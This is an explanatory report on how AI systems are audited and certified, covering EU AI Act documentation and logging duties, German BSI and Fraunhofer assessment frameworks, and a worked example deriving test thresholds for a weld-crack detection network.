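# Auditing and Certifying AI Systems: Requirements, Methods and Schemes

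## What auditing an AI system means and what makes it hard

An AI audit is a systematic, documented and independent check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. An independent body can then issue a certificate to confirm formally that the system or organisation meets a set of requirements. Auditors have long examined company accounts, factories and IT security in this way. They began auditing AI later, once software that learns from data was being used in cars, hospitals and border control, where a malfunction can injure people. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems and calls for proof that providers meet them.

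Many proposals for how to supply such proof come from Germany. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is the country's cyber security authority. The TÜV-Verband is the association of the TÜV companies, which inspect cars, lifts and industrial plants. The Fraunhofer institutes do applied research, among them the Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin.

### The terms, explained with a car

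Most of the procedures for checking AI systems also exist for cars. Before a new model goes on sale, a conformity assessment has to show that it meets the legal requirements for brakes, lights and exhaust. For some products the provider carries out this assessment, and for others an outside body does. A few years later, the owner takes the car to an inspection station for an audit, in which an engineer works through a fixed list of checks. Every item on the list has to be an audit criterion, meaning a requirement precise enough for evidence to show whether it is met. "At least 1.6 millimetres of tread" qualifies, but "safe tyres" is too vague. If the car passes, the station issues a certificate, which is a formal statement of the result, in the form of a document and a sticker. Accreditation is an official body's confirmation that the station's inspectors are competent and impartial.

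A rental company that hopes to reassure business customers about its fleet might want an attestation report, which has no counterpart at the inspection station. The company describes how it maintains the cars, and an auditor examines whether the description is accurate and whether the maintenance controls meet a set of criteria. The auditor then writes an opinion, with reservations where necessary. Customers get a report that they have to read and judge for themselves, rather than a certificate.

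The procedures also follow separate standards. Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, listed several when it complained that draft German rules on proving IT security hardly referred to recognised audit standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the impartiality, competence and independence of certifiers. ISO/IEC 27006-1 covers the accreditation of bodies that certify information-security management, and ISO 19011 covers the auditing of management systems. Attestation reports under C5, BSI's criteria for cloud services, are based on the auditing standard ISAE 3000.

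*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. This capacity depends on the system itself and on its documentation, its logs, the traceability of its data and whether outsiders get access. The paper distinguishes auditability from two properties often confused with it. Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available, and explainability means that humans can follow how it reaches its decisions. An AI system can be auditable to some degree while remaining opaque, just as an inspector can measure a car's braking force without blueprints or an understanding of the hydraulics. Both transparency and explainability still make the auditor's work easier.

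How much an audit can establish without access to a system's internal workings is disputed, as the COMPAS case shows. US courts have used COMPAS, a proprietary tool, to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants later did. As Verma and colleagues recount, the journalists found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. They found this disparity without seeing the formula, which the vendor kept secret. The vendor rejected the charge of bias, and the argument dragged on because no outsider could examine how the tool weighted its inputs to determine where the disparity came from.

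### Organisation, process and system

An auditor can examine three things. The first is the organisation, meaning its policies, division of responsibilities and handling of risks. The second is the development process of a particular system, meaning how the developers chose the data, what they recorded and how they tested. The third is the finished system and how it responds to inputs.

Verma and colleagues, following Jakob Mökander's work, call an audit of outputs "narrow" and an audit of governance and development "broad". A narrow audit can go ahead without the provider's permission, as ProPublica's did. A broad audit needs the provider's cooperation because the evidence comes from its files and staff, but it can uncover why a system misbehaves. Verma and colleagues consider the broad audit more complete and read the AI Act as requiring it. It is more complete only if someone also tests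 the system, because a provider can follow good procedures and still produce a bad system.

### How a machine-learning system comes about

A neural network, such as one that recognises traffic signs, is a large structure of simple, densely connected processing elements. Developing a neural network differs from ordinary programming. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021), a whitepaper from a joint workshop of BSI, the TÜV-Verband and Fraunhofer HHI, divides the network's life into five phases: planning, data, training, evaluation and operation.

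In planning, the developers decide which signs the system must recognise, under which conditions, and how many mistakes are tolerable. They then collect photographs and attach the correct answer to each. Nobody writes rules such as "red and octagonal means stop". The network has parameters, often more than 100 million of them, which are numbers that determine how strongly its elements influence one another. Training adjusts these numbers automatically until the network's answers on the collected photographs come close to the correct ones. If xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its correct label, f the network with parameters θ, and L a measure of error, training looks for parameters that make the average error over n photographs small:

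(1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The formula contains only the photographs in the collection, so evaluation tests whether the network also works on other photographs by running it on data not used in training. In operation, the network is one component among several. A camera films the road, a conventional program cuts out the part of the image with the sign, the network classifies it, and the result goes to the driver's display.

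In real projects, developers do not go through the phases in order. They evaluate early, change settings, collect more data and train again, and they may have to adapt the network after it has gone into service. Berghoff and colleagues observed in 2021 that developers have no standard procedure for this work and rely on intuition and experience. They also noted that developers often start from networks and datasets made by others, because good data and training from scratch are expensive. An auditor then has to assess components whose history even the developer may not know.

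BSI has tried out an audit on such a traffic-sign system. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023), a BSI presentation, reports that the classifier reached more than 99% accuracy under standard conditions. The auditors applied some of the project's 50 generic requirements. Under one, the data for training, testing and evaluation had to be independent of each other. The source code showed a split into three separate sets, so the system passed. Another limited the worst-case error, which the auditors translated into at least 90% accuracy in heavy rain. The network classified 2,031 of 2,580 images correctly, or 78.7%, and failed. When the auditors manipulated the images to cause errors, accuracy fell to 21.4%. The development process therefore passed its check, but the finished system failed twice. None of the checks covered the third object, the organisation, or whether it would notice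 such failures on the road.

### Three technical difficulties, and some that are not technical

*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), a second whitepaper from the same partners, gives three reasons why AI is harder to audit than classical software: the size of its input space, its dependence on training data, and a complex inner structure that people cannot interpret.

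Auditors cannot test an image recognition system on every possible input. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels. That allows 256 to the power of 3,072 different images, a number with about 7,400 digits. Most of these are meaningless noise, but those that could show a traffic sign in different weather, at different angles or behind a branch are still far too many to test. Auditors of ordinary machines cannot test everything either, but they know how the machine behaves between the tested points. Brakes that hold at 50 and at 100 kilometres an hour will also hold at 75. With neural networks this inference is unsafe. One of the talks behind the 2022 whitepaper described how an attacker could put a specially designed sticker on a stop marking so that a car's recognition system misses the marking and the car drives on. Mathematical proof of correct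 behaviour could in principle replace testing, but in 2021 it worked only under very restricted conditions and did not scale to large networks. Auditors therefore have to test a sample of inputs and work out statistically what conclusions it can support.

Because AI systems depend on data, faults can enter them before training begins. Labels may be wrong, important situations may be missing, or an attacker may have added manipulated examples, which is called poisoning. Good average performance can hide such faults. The 2021 whitepaper gives the example of skin cancer detection, where a system may do better than the alternatives overall but much worse for Black patients. An auditor therefore has to assess the dataset as well as the software, and needs ways to measure its quality. BSI has since drafted a catalogue of 143 metrics and methods for assessing training data, according to heise online's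 *Data quality*.

The third difficulty is that reading the system does not help much. In classical software, an auditor can follow the code line by line to find the instruction that causes an error. The code of a neural network mostly describes how to train and run it, while its behaviour depends on millions of numbers with no individual meaning. This makes malfunctions and attacks hard to find and repair. There are exceptions, such as a lane-keeping system presented in another workshop talk, in which a network of just 19 artificial neurons did the steering. Its makers could identify what each cell contributed to a decision. However, the small network received its input from a conventional image-processing network, and the speakers said that larger deep-learning models could not be interpreted to this degree.

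These three difficulties come from the technology itself. Verma and colleagues add obstacles that would remain even if researchers solved all three. Developers tend to see documentation as slow and optional, so records are often incomplete. Some companies cite trade secrets to refuse access. Many auditing tools exist, but Ojewale and colleagues concluded from interviews with 35 auditors that the tools fall short of what accountability requires. Laws state abstract principles, some of which conflict, such as openness and security. The technology has also changed since 2022. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that one-off audits based on documents cannot keep pace with AI agents, which act on their own, write code and may exist only briefly.

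### The Certification Readiness Matrix

According to BSI, auditors need reliable test criteria, methods and tools before anyone can issue security certificates for AI. The 2022 whitepaper proposes a table, the Certification Readiness Matrix, for tracking which of these already exist. Its rows are the phases of the lifecycle, plus the system's embedding in an organisation, a use case and the physical world. Its columns are seven technical aspects. Each cell can receive a score from 0 (no auditability) to 10 (full auditability).

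| Aspect | Meaning | Auditability in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Resistance to attacks, including manipulated inputs, poisoned data and the extraction of private information | Lagging |
| Safety | Protection of people, organisations and property against harm | Lagging |
| Performance | Results on the relevant metrics | Partly advanced |
| Robustness | Resistance to natural variation in the inputs, including situations absent from training | Lagging |
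| Interpretability and explainability | Whether humans can understand the decision process | Lagging |
| Traceability | Records of design decisions, data, models, training and operation | Advanced |
| Risk management | Finding, analysing and ranking risks, and acting to reduce them | Advanced |

The score rates the means of checking a system, not the system's quality. A brake test bench would earn a 10 even if every car tested on it failed. Likewise, a fragile network deserves a high robustness score if auditors can reliably measure how fragile it is.

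Berghoff and colleagues filled in the matrix after an October 2021 workshop with ten talks on subjects from self-driving cars to biometrics. They scored each use case by phase and aspect, then published the highest score any use case received in each cell.

Two hypothetical use cases illustrate the effect: an airport gate that compares faces with passports and an app that assesses photographs of moles.

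| Cell | Airport gate | Skin app | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation, traceability | 9 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Evaluation, performance | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Evaluation, robustness | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Training, security | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The maximum column combines the gate's logs with the app's robustness tests, a combination that no auditor of either system could achieve. Adding use cases can raise the maximum but never lower it, whereas a third use case with zeros everywhere would lower the average. The maximum therefore represents the best practice available anywhere. This fits the whitepaper's aim of showing what is already possible in principle, but it does not indicate what a typical provider can expect. For example, a high interpretability score for the 19-neuron steering network would enter the aggregate but would not help an auditor of a large model.

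Using the maximum score is defensible when the aim is to steer research. A low maximum identifies a problem that no participant has solved, whereas a high maximum over mostly low scores suggests that a method exists and needs transferring to other fields. The low maximums are therefore more informative, though some may reflect gaps in the workshop programme. The matrix was devised only after the workshop, no speaker had been asked to cover all of it, and no talk did.

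The ranking is plausible. Traceability, risk management and, to some extent, performance ranked highest, which Berghoff and colleagues attribute to classical auditing's long experience with records and procedures. They did not expect security, safety, robustness or interpretability to become fully auditable in the near future. The talk on biometrics shows this divide within a single system. Auditors have established tests for how often a biometric system lets in the wrong person, but a system can do well on them and still be open to attacks on the underlying network. Tools for such attacks have since become common, but *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still finds them insufficient on their own, because an audit has to start with a defined claim about robustness, not with whichever test is available.

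The numbers behind the ranking are less reliable. The whitepaper states that its scores rest on its authors' experience and intuition, merely illustrate the method and should not be overrated. It omits the scores for individual talks to avoid misunderstandings, so outsiders cannot recompute the aggregate. Taking a maximum makes the scores even less reliable because it favours the most generous guess. If ten guesses of the same true value are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of one point, the highest will on average be about one and a half points too high. The matrix also leaves out bias, data privacy and human oversight, all of which the AI Act addresses, so even a completely green matrix would not amount to readiness for the Act.

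Two more recent methods use written scoring rules. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a method for audits against the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, uses 159 questions and 26 rules for deciding conformity. Assessors still have to use judgement, but a second assessor can retrace their steps. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) rates each lifecycle stage from 1 to 4 and uses the lowest rating as the overall result, so a system with three excellent stages and one that the auditors could not access receives a 1. Taking the minimum suits a buyer deciding whether to rely on a particular system, while the matrix's maximum is more useful for planning research.

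### What became of the matrix

The 2022 whitepaper aimed to work out scoring requirements for every cell within one year and then update the matrix. Those requirements do not seem to have appeared. In August 2026 Fraunhofer HHI's *Auditing and Certification of AI Systems*, a web page on the institute's work in this field, still listed only the two whitepapers and described the matrix as an "initial concept". The publication list in Fraunhofer HHI's *Evaluation of the Quality of AI Systems* runs to 2026 and contains no scoring scheme either. The partners did continue to meet. UMNAI's *AI Forum 2022* (2022), an announcement by a company with a speaker on the programme, describes a third workshop, which focused on explainable AI in medicine and was meant to build on the matrix.

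BSI extended the concept in June 2023, when von Twickel presented it with two further dimensions, the specific conditions of a use case and the progress of research and development over time. Both are captured by comparing several matrices. The airport gate and the skin app would each have their own, and a new set would follow every year or so. This is a modest step, since the 2022 whitepaper had already mentioned comparisons between applications and over time. It does correct the main weakness of the aggregate, because separate matrices keep the differences that a maximum hides. But comparison makes even greater demands on the scoring. Without fixed rules, nobody can tell whether a rise from 4 to 6 reflects better audit methods or a more optimistic assessor. The same presentation listed usable indicators of trustworthiness, and shared data and test scenarios for making audits comparable,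 among the open tasks.

BSI later developed criteria for particular fields. This fits the 2021 whitepaper, which recommended starting with selected critical use cases and generalising from them to a modular toolbox. BSI's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Diagnostic and Prognosis Systems* describes a feasibility study in which Fraunhofer HHI developed prototype requirements for AI that analyses electrocardiograms, when no testing tools were in general use. BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) pairs criteria with suitable test methods and a process for applying them. According to usd's *A5* (2026), a notice by a security consultancy, BSI published the general module in the summer of 2026 as a draft audit framework and invited comments until 31 August. The framework's first criteria apply regardless of technology and application. Its audit method follows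 C5 and ISAE 3000, the basis for attestation reports.

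## Turning a risk into criteria an auditor can check

An auditor still has to fit general criteria, like those in BSI's draft framework, to each system. For example, two auditors could test the same traffic-sign system against the requirement "the system must be robust", one with blurred photographs and the other with snowy ones, and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

BSI's auditors avoided this problem in their heavy-rain test by specifying five things: the object (the classifier alone), the application domain (the conditions in which the system has to work, including heavy rain), the metric (accuracy), the threshold (90%) and the evidence (the test result). If any of these is missing, the provider can dispute the result. Without a stated domain, for example, the provider could cite the network's much better score under standard conditions.

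*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for turning a general concern into criteria an auditor can check. The book is the English edition of the AI Assessment Catalog, which Fraunhofer IAIS, a German institute for data analysis and AI, first published in German in July 2021. Developers can use it to build and document a system, and auditors can use it to plan an examination. The provider first derives criteria from the possible harms, then uses test results and other evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

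### A weld inspection system, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer of pressure vessels wants to use a neural network to look for cracks in X-ray images of weld seams. The network clears images in which it finds no crack and sends the rest to a human inspector. Every vessel then goes through a pressure test before delivery. This example and its figures are invented.

The manufacturer begins with a short profile of the system, covering its task, its inputs and outputs, the role of humans, the uses for which it is unsuitable and whether the network keeps learning in operation. The profile also has to define which components belong to the object being audited. Poretschkin and colleagues include the software that directly surrounds a model, because a good model can fail if its inputs are badly prepared. In a self-driving car with pedestrian detection, they would include the software that checks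 the detector's outputs for consistency, but not the route planning. For the weld system, the object includes the program that crops the X-ray image, the network, the rule that turns its score into "clear" or "inspect", and the inspector's screen. It excludes the X-ray machine and the pressure test.

The manufacturer then analyses protection needs, using a method borrowed from BSI's guidance on IT security. For each of six dimensions, it rates the damage that a failure could cause as low, medium or high.

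| Dimension | What it covers | Rating for the weld system |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Correct results on normal and disturbed inputs, interception of unsuitable inputs, realistic estimates of uncertainty | High: a vessel with a missed crack can burst |
| Fairness | Unjustified disadvantages for individuals or groups | Low: the images show steel, and no decision concerns a person |
| Autonomy and control | Division of work between humans and the system, and information for users | Medium: inspectors never see the cleared images |
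| Transparency | Whether users and experts can understand, reproduce and check results | Medium: inspectors need to know where the suspected crack is |
| Safety and security | Accidents caused by badly designed surrounding software, and attacks | High: a software failure could clear images that the network never examined |
| Data protection | Personal data and trade secrets | Medium: images may reveal customers' designs |

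A dimension rated low needs no further assessment, so the manufacturer in this example can skip the whole fairness chapter. Reliability is the only dimension that can never be rated low. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if a system's wrong results did no harm at all, a generator of random outputs could replace it.

For the five remaining dimensions, the manufacturer has to analyse the risks in detail. Reliability has five risk areas: errors on regular inputs, disturbed or manipulated inputs, inputs outside the application domain, poor estimates of uncertainty, and changes during operation. The catalogue lists typical risks, but the manufacturer must also look for others. It then sets an objective for each relevant risk, describing when the remaining risk would be acceptable. How strict the objective should be depends on the use. A handwriting recogniser that suggests words can be allowed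 more mistakes than one that verifies signatures on contracts.

### From a missed crack to a threshold

The risk to be controlled is that a cracked weld reaches a customer. Suppose the plant X-rays 20,000 weld sections a year, of which 1%, or 200, contain a crack. Let m be the share of cracked sections that the system wrongly clears, and assume that the pressure test catches 80% of those. The expected number of cracked sections leaving the plant each year is then

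20,000 × 0.01 × m × (1 − 0.8) = 40 · m

If the manufacturer will tolerate 0.4 a year, or two in five years, m can be at most 0.4 / 40 = 1%. The system must therefore flag at least 99% of cracked sections.

The choice of metric matters as much as the threshold. A system that cleared every image would classify 19,800 of the 20,000 sections correctly, an accuracy of 99%, but find no cracks. The share of cracked sections flagged is a better metric, but a system could reach 100% on it by flagging everything, so the criterion also needs a limit on false alarms. If that limit is 5% of sound sections, inspectors will have to check up to 990 false alarms a year, or about four every working day.

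| Element | Criterion for missed cracks |
|---|---|
| Object | Image preparation, network and decision rule |
| Application domain | Seams in carbon steel 8 to 20 mm thick, X-rayed on the plant's two machines at fixed settings; cracks at least 2 mm long |
| Metric | Share of cracked sections flagged, and share of sound sections flagged |
| Threshold | At least 99% of cracked sections and at most 5% of sound ones |
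| Evidence | Test report on images kept out of training, with the true condition established by cutting the welds open and an explanation of every miss |

The test set also has to contain enough cracks, since with only 50 a single miss would already put the result at 98%.

Several inputs to the calculation are judgements. The tolerance of 0.4 a year does not come from a formula, and engineers could disagree about the 2 mm. The crack rate of 1% comes from earlier human inspections, which will have missed some cracks. The least certain input is the pressure test's 80% detection rate, because the test may also miss the fine cracks that the network overlooks. If it caught only half of the cracks the network missed, the system would have to flag 99.6% of cracked sections, and if it caught none, 99.8%. An auditor should therefore ask how the pressure test performs on cracks that the network has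 missed, and not accept a figure for cracks in general.

Other risk areas need their own criteria. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*, a 2023 white paper on test tools, gives the example of dirt on a factory sensor, which can cause a system to overlook defects. The weld manufacturer could require the system to meet the same 99% with a defined amount of dirt on the detector, or to send every image taken in that condition to an inspector.

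### Measures, gaps and conflicts

Once the criteria are set, the manufacturer documents what it has done to meet them. Poretschkin and colleagues group these measures by whether they concern the data, the development of the AI component, the surrounding software or operation. Each measure requires a written explanation, a test report, a description of a process, or some combination of these. The manufacturer might collect extra images of rare crack types, test the network on them, add a rule that sends overexposed images to an inspector, and have a person re-examine 200 cleared images every month. It need not adopt every measure in the catalogue, as long as the ones it chooses are sufficient together.

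An assessor can judge the system on this documentation alone, but repeating the tests independently gives more assurance. Before the system goes into service, the assessor can judge only whether the planned monthly re-examination would be adequate. Checking that staff carry it out requires an audit during operation.

The manufacturer then argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, first for each risk area, then for each dimension and finally for the system as a whole. A system that misses a criterion can still pass. If the system flagged 98.7% of cracked sections, an expected 0.52 cracked sections would leave the plant each year instead of 0.4. The manufacturer could retrain the network, exclude the thickest steel from the application domain or add a second check. It could also try to defend the gap, because the catalogue allows an assessor to accept gaps that stay within reasonable limits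 if the provider plausibly shows that a conflict between dimensions makes them unavoidable. Under that wording, the manufacturer could not justify the gap by pointing to high costs.

Such conflicts are common. More transparency can help attackers, and meeting some definitions of fairness reduces measured accuracy when the test data reflect unfair treatment. In the weld example, a subcontractor that is paid for every accepted seam and can see the network's exact score could vary the X-ray exposure until a doubtful seam passes. Since security has a higher protection need here than transparency, the manufacturer would show the scores only to its own inspectors. The catalogue offers no formula for such decisions, so the provider has to weigh the dimensions by the damage that could result and write down its reasons.

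### Applications built on foundation models

The procedure depends on a known purpose, which a foundation model does not have. Such a model, for example the language model behind a chatbot, is trained on very large and varied datasets and can serve many tasks. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) therefore assess each application and treat the foundation model as one of its components. They compare this with programming, where a team that lets a model write part of its code still tests the finished program against the specification.

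They argue that trustworthiness can only be shown for a specific application. No collection of test results can cover an open-ended number of tasks, and no one can decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness without knowing what the system is for. The possible damage also depends on the use, since the same ability to recognise people in camera images could be used to switch on a porch light or to help run a driverless regional train.

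The adapted procedure has six steps: the developer defines the task and application domain, analyses the risks and chooses metrics, selects a foundation model, selects data, builds and tests the application, and monitors it in operation. The main addition is the selection of a foundation model. Public benchmarks help with this choice, but they only compare models on standard tasks, so they cannot replace tests of the application. If the weld manufacturer built its system on a general image model, it would probably need fewer training images, but the 99% criterion and the test set would stay the same.

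Defining the application domain is harder for language than for welds. Mock and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model reads about a coin and must work out which side ends up on top. The domain covers texts with up to two flips, so a text with three flips is outside it. Nobody can define the domain this precisely for a chatbot that answers customers' questions, and even the correct answer may be a matter of opinion.

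Mock and colleagues suggest settling conflicts with a weighted sum of metrics, with weights that reflect the application's risks. This is risky because a good score on one metric can offset a bad score on another. With equal weights, an applicant-screening tool that scores 0.99 on reliability and 0.50 on fairness gets 0.745, slightly more than a tool with 0.74 on both. The sum is safe only for choosing between systems that already meet a minimum in every dimension. The white paper also calls for such minimum targets, so an auditor should check them before looking at the sum.

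### ZERTIFIZIERTE KI and the new edition

The catalogue describes which tests a provider might need but does not supply the software to run them. ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("certified AI"), a project in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia led by Fraunhofer IAIS, addressed part of this gap. Its other members were the universities of Bonn, Aachen and Cologne, the standards institute DIN, and BSI. The project ended on 7 December 2026. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's closing press release, *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026), the members developed a uniform way to specify what is being tested and built a test platform with prototype tools for models and data.

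The 2023 white paper explains that the tools need a common platform because auditors must be able to repeat each test and compare the results, even though medicine and self-driving cars require different tests. The tools it lists include AIBench for benchmarking, ScrutinAI for visually exploring a model's errors, a fuzzing tool that feeds a system altered inputs to provoke failures, and a method for assessing uncertainty. In the weld example, such tools could supply the test reports, but the manufacturer would still have to choose the thresholds.

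The project tried its platform and tools with companies from several industries. Its leader, Fabian Malms, concluded that the trustworthiness of AI can be demonstrated "on real systems in real companies" as well as on paper. This is the project's own assessment, and its strength as evidence depends on how demanding the companies' criteria were and whether any system failed.

The trials also informed a new edition of the catalogue, published as the project closed. Its main change is to link the dimensions and criteria in detail to the requirements of the AI Act. The earlier edition could refer only to the Commission's draft and covered four points and part of a fifth in the draft's list of required technical documentation. The new references show providers which legal requirement a piece of evidence supports. The catalogue is still not a harmonised standard, so using it does not create a presumption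 that the provider has met the law.

At the project's close, Maximilian Poretschkin, the catalogue's lead author, said that AI agents, which plan and act on their own, pose new challenges for auditors. He presented the project's results as a starting point for solutions. The catalogue's 2023 edition assumes that an application has a single AI component and does not cover how several AI components interact.

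### Can a provider choose easy targets?

If the weld manufacturer decided to tolerate four cracked sections a year instead of 0.4, the required detection rate would fall from 99% to 90%, and a much worse system would pass. Poretschkin and colleagues leave this possibility open because they want the catalogue to work for every kind of application, and any fixed number would be too strict for some and too lax for others. As a safeguard, they require the provider to explain why each metric and target suits the application, and an expert judges whether the explanation is plausible. A manufacturer would find it hard to defend four potentially dangerous vessels a year to an independent engineer, but the requirement is much weaker if no such person reviews the explanation.

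Two trials by researchers in Graz support this. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, applied the catalogue to an art installation in which a film changes with the emotions on a viewer's face. They examined reliability and fairness and refused to certify the system. Its developers had not defined any fairness metrics or identified which groups might be at a disadvantage, and both documentation and robustness tests were incomplete. The researchers found that the catalogue gave the assessment a clear structure but was cumbersome and slow to use. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), on software that matches people with jobs, likewise reports that the process required a lot of documentation but helped reveal missing records and unclear system boundaries.

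In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) then rebuilt and improved the emotion recogniser and reassessed it, and this time it passed on both dimensions. Its accuracy was 68.19%, above the minimum of 60%, which the paper does not derive from the consequences of an error. Accuracy was almost 8 percentage points lower for the worst-served ethnic group than for the best-served one. The researchers considered this gap acceptable but did not name a limit. For people aged 70 or over, accuracy was only 45.61%. They accepted this as well, because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that this problem would have to be solved before the system was used for other purposes.

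These decisions may be reasonable for an art installation, where a mistake only sends the film down the wrong path. But the researchers acknowledge that they developed the system, set its targets and assessed it themselves. In the two trials, the catalogue was better at exposing missing targets than weak ones.

The second trial also shows how higher confidence can be the wrong target. The rebuilt original model averaged only 27% confidence in its answers, barely above the 25% of a blind guess among four emotions, although about 54% of its answers were correct. Autischer and colleagues counted the improved model's 78.7% confidence as progress. If that figure and the 68.19% accuracy are averages over the same images, the model went from far underconfident to about ten points overconfident. For the weld system, overconfidence would be the more dangerous fault, because an inspector never sees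 an image that the network confidently clears. A better target would limit the difference between confidence and accuracy.

Fixed thresholds would prevent a provider from weakening the requirement and would make results comparable. They work for tyres because 1.6 millimetres of tread does much the same job on every car. But AI systems with the same score can pose very different risks. If a standard required all weld inspection systems to flag 99% of cracked sections, a plant where 5% of sections are cracked would deliver five times as many cracked sections to customers as the plant in the example, or two a year instead of 0.4.

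It would make more sense to fix the tolerated harm and let each plant calculate the detection rate it needs. A regulator, an insurer or the customers could set the tolerance for a whole class of pressure vessels, so that the manufacturer doesn't make the choice it would be most tempted to bend in its own favour. The manufacturer could still understate its crack rate or overstate how well its pressure test works, but an auditor can check both against records. The provider should also have to file its targets before the final test. The catalogue's steps put criteria before measures, but a company that writes its documentation after testing can set a threshold of 60% knowing that its system scores 68%.

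## Documentation, data records and logs

Auditors need dated records to tell whether a provider set its target before or after the test. Most other questions about a system's origins also depend on records, because a trained network is a file of numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers which images the network was trained on, who labelled the images or how many earlier versions failed.

### Tracing one version back

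Suppose an auditor visits the maker of pressure vessels and finds version 2.3 of the weld network running on the inspection computer. According to the test report, version 2.3 flags 99% of cracked sections. The auditor first computes the fingerprint of the network file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and compares it with the one in the report. If the report has no fingerprint, the auditor cannot tell whether the network in use is the one that passed the test.

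The next step is to trace the version to the training run that produced it. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends giving each run a unique ID so that someone can later reconstruct how the model was made. The auditor should find the code version, settings, software libraries and exact datasets recorded under that ID. Without them, the manufacturer cannot repeat the training or explain why version 2.3 behaves differently from 2.2. Even with a complete record, retraining seldom produces an identical file, because small rounding differences between computers add up. The auditor should therefore compare the retrained model's test results with the original's, rather than the files' fingerprints.

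The auditor can also use the run record to find the lists of training and test images. Suppose the network flagged 396 of 400 cracked test images, exactly the 99% target. No image is on both lists, but the manufacturer X-rays some seams twice, and 100 of those 400 images show seams that also appear, in a different shot, among the training images. If the network flagged all 100, it flagged 296 of the other 300, or 98.7%, and missed the target. The auditor can discover this overlap only if each image has a seam number, because two shots of the same seam have different image numbers.

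Finally, the auditor needs to know what people decided during development. For example, a developer may have removed 300 images as outliers. A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, advises providers to record the reason for such deletions and keep a sample of the deleted data. Without the sample, nobody can check whether the developer removed faulty images or merely difficult ones.

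### What the AI Act requires in the file

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, a page in its online guide to the Act, lists the minimum contents under nine headings. The weld system may not count as high-risk, since it is a factory tool and not part of the vessel, but it can illustrate what an auditor would want to see under each heading.

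| Annex IV heading | Evidence that would satisfy an auditor of the weld system |
|---|---|
| 1. General description: purpose, versions, hardware, user interface, instructions | A version number and fingerprint that match the installed file; instructions that limit use to carbon steel 8 to 20 mm thick |
| 2. Development: methods, design choices, architecture, data, human oversight, tests, cybersecurity | The run record; a sheet for each dataset with its origin and labelling procedure; dated and signed test reports |
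| 3. Capabilities, limits, foreseeable errors and control | Detection rates for each steel thickness and crack type; an explanation of every miss |
| 4. Why the metrics are appropriate | The calculation that leads from 0.4 tolerated cracked sections a year to a 99% detection rate |
| 5. Risk management | A list that links each risk to a measure, a test and a responsible person |
| 6. Changes during the lifecycle | For each change, the date, the reason, and test results before and after |
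| 7. Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | The edition and clauses of each standard, with reasons for any gaps |
| 8. EU declaration of conformity | A signed copy that identifies this system |
| 9. Monitoring after market entry | The plan for re-examining 200 cleared images a month, including what happens if an inspector finds a crack |

Under the second heading, the file must include "all test reports", dated and signed. If the manufacturer tested ten versions and filed only the report on the one that passed, the auditor could not tell whether that network was good or had passed by chance. AESIA also wants each test record to identify the versions of the data and the system, and recommends a list of the experiments behind the choice of model. An auditor can compare that list with the run IDs and ask about any that are missing.

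*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left Annex IV unchanged but altered who has to meet it, when and in what form. Articles 11 and 12 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For machinery, the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit individual duties where the product's own legislation already protects people equally well.

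Small and medium-sized companies may supply the Annex IV information in simplified form, and the amendment extends this option to "small mid-caps". Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, gives the limits as fewer than 750 employees and either at most €150 million in turnover or at most €129 million in total assets. Companies that choose this option must use the Commission's form, which notified bodies must accept. The form can shorten the descriptions, but companies must still demonstrate compliance. A 700-person medical device manufacturer, for example, would still need run records and test reports to support its shorter answers.

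Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system enters the market. AESIA illustrates this with a fictional start-up that deposits the access details for its backups with a notary. A start-up can easily close within ten years, and each EU state has to determine how its authorities can still access the documentation if that happens.

### Event logs

Technical documentation describes how a system was developed and how it should work, while logs record what it did in use. Article 12 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) says high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market and supervise its daily operation.

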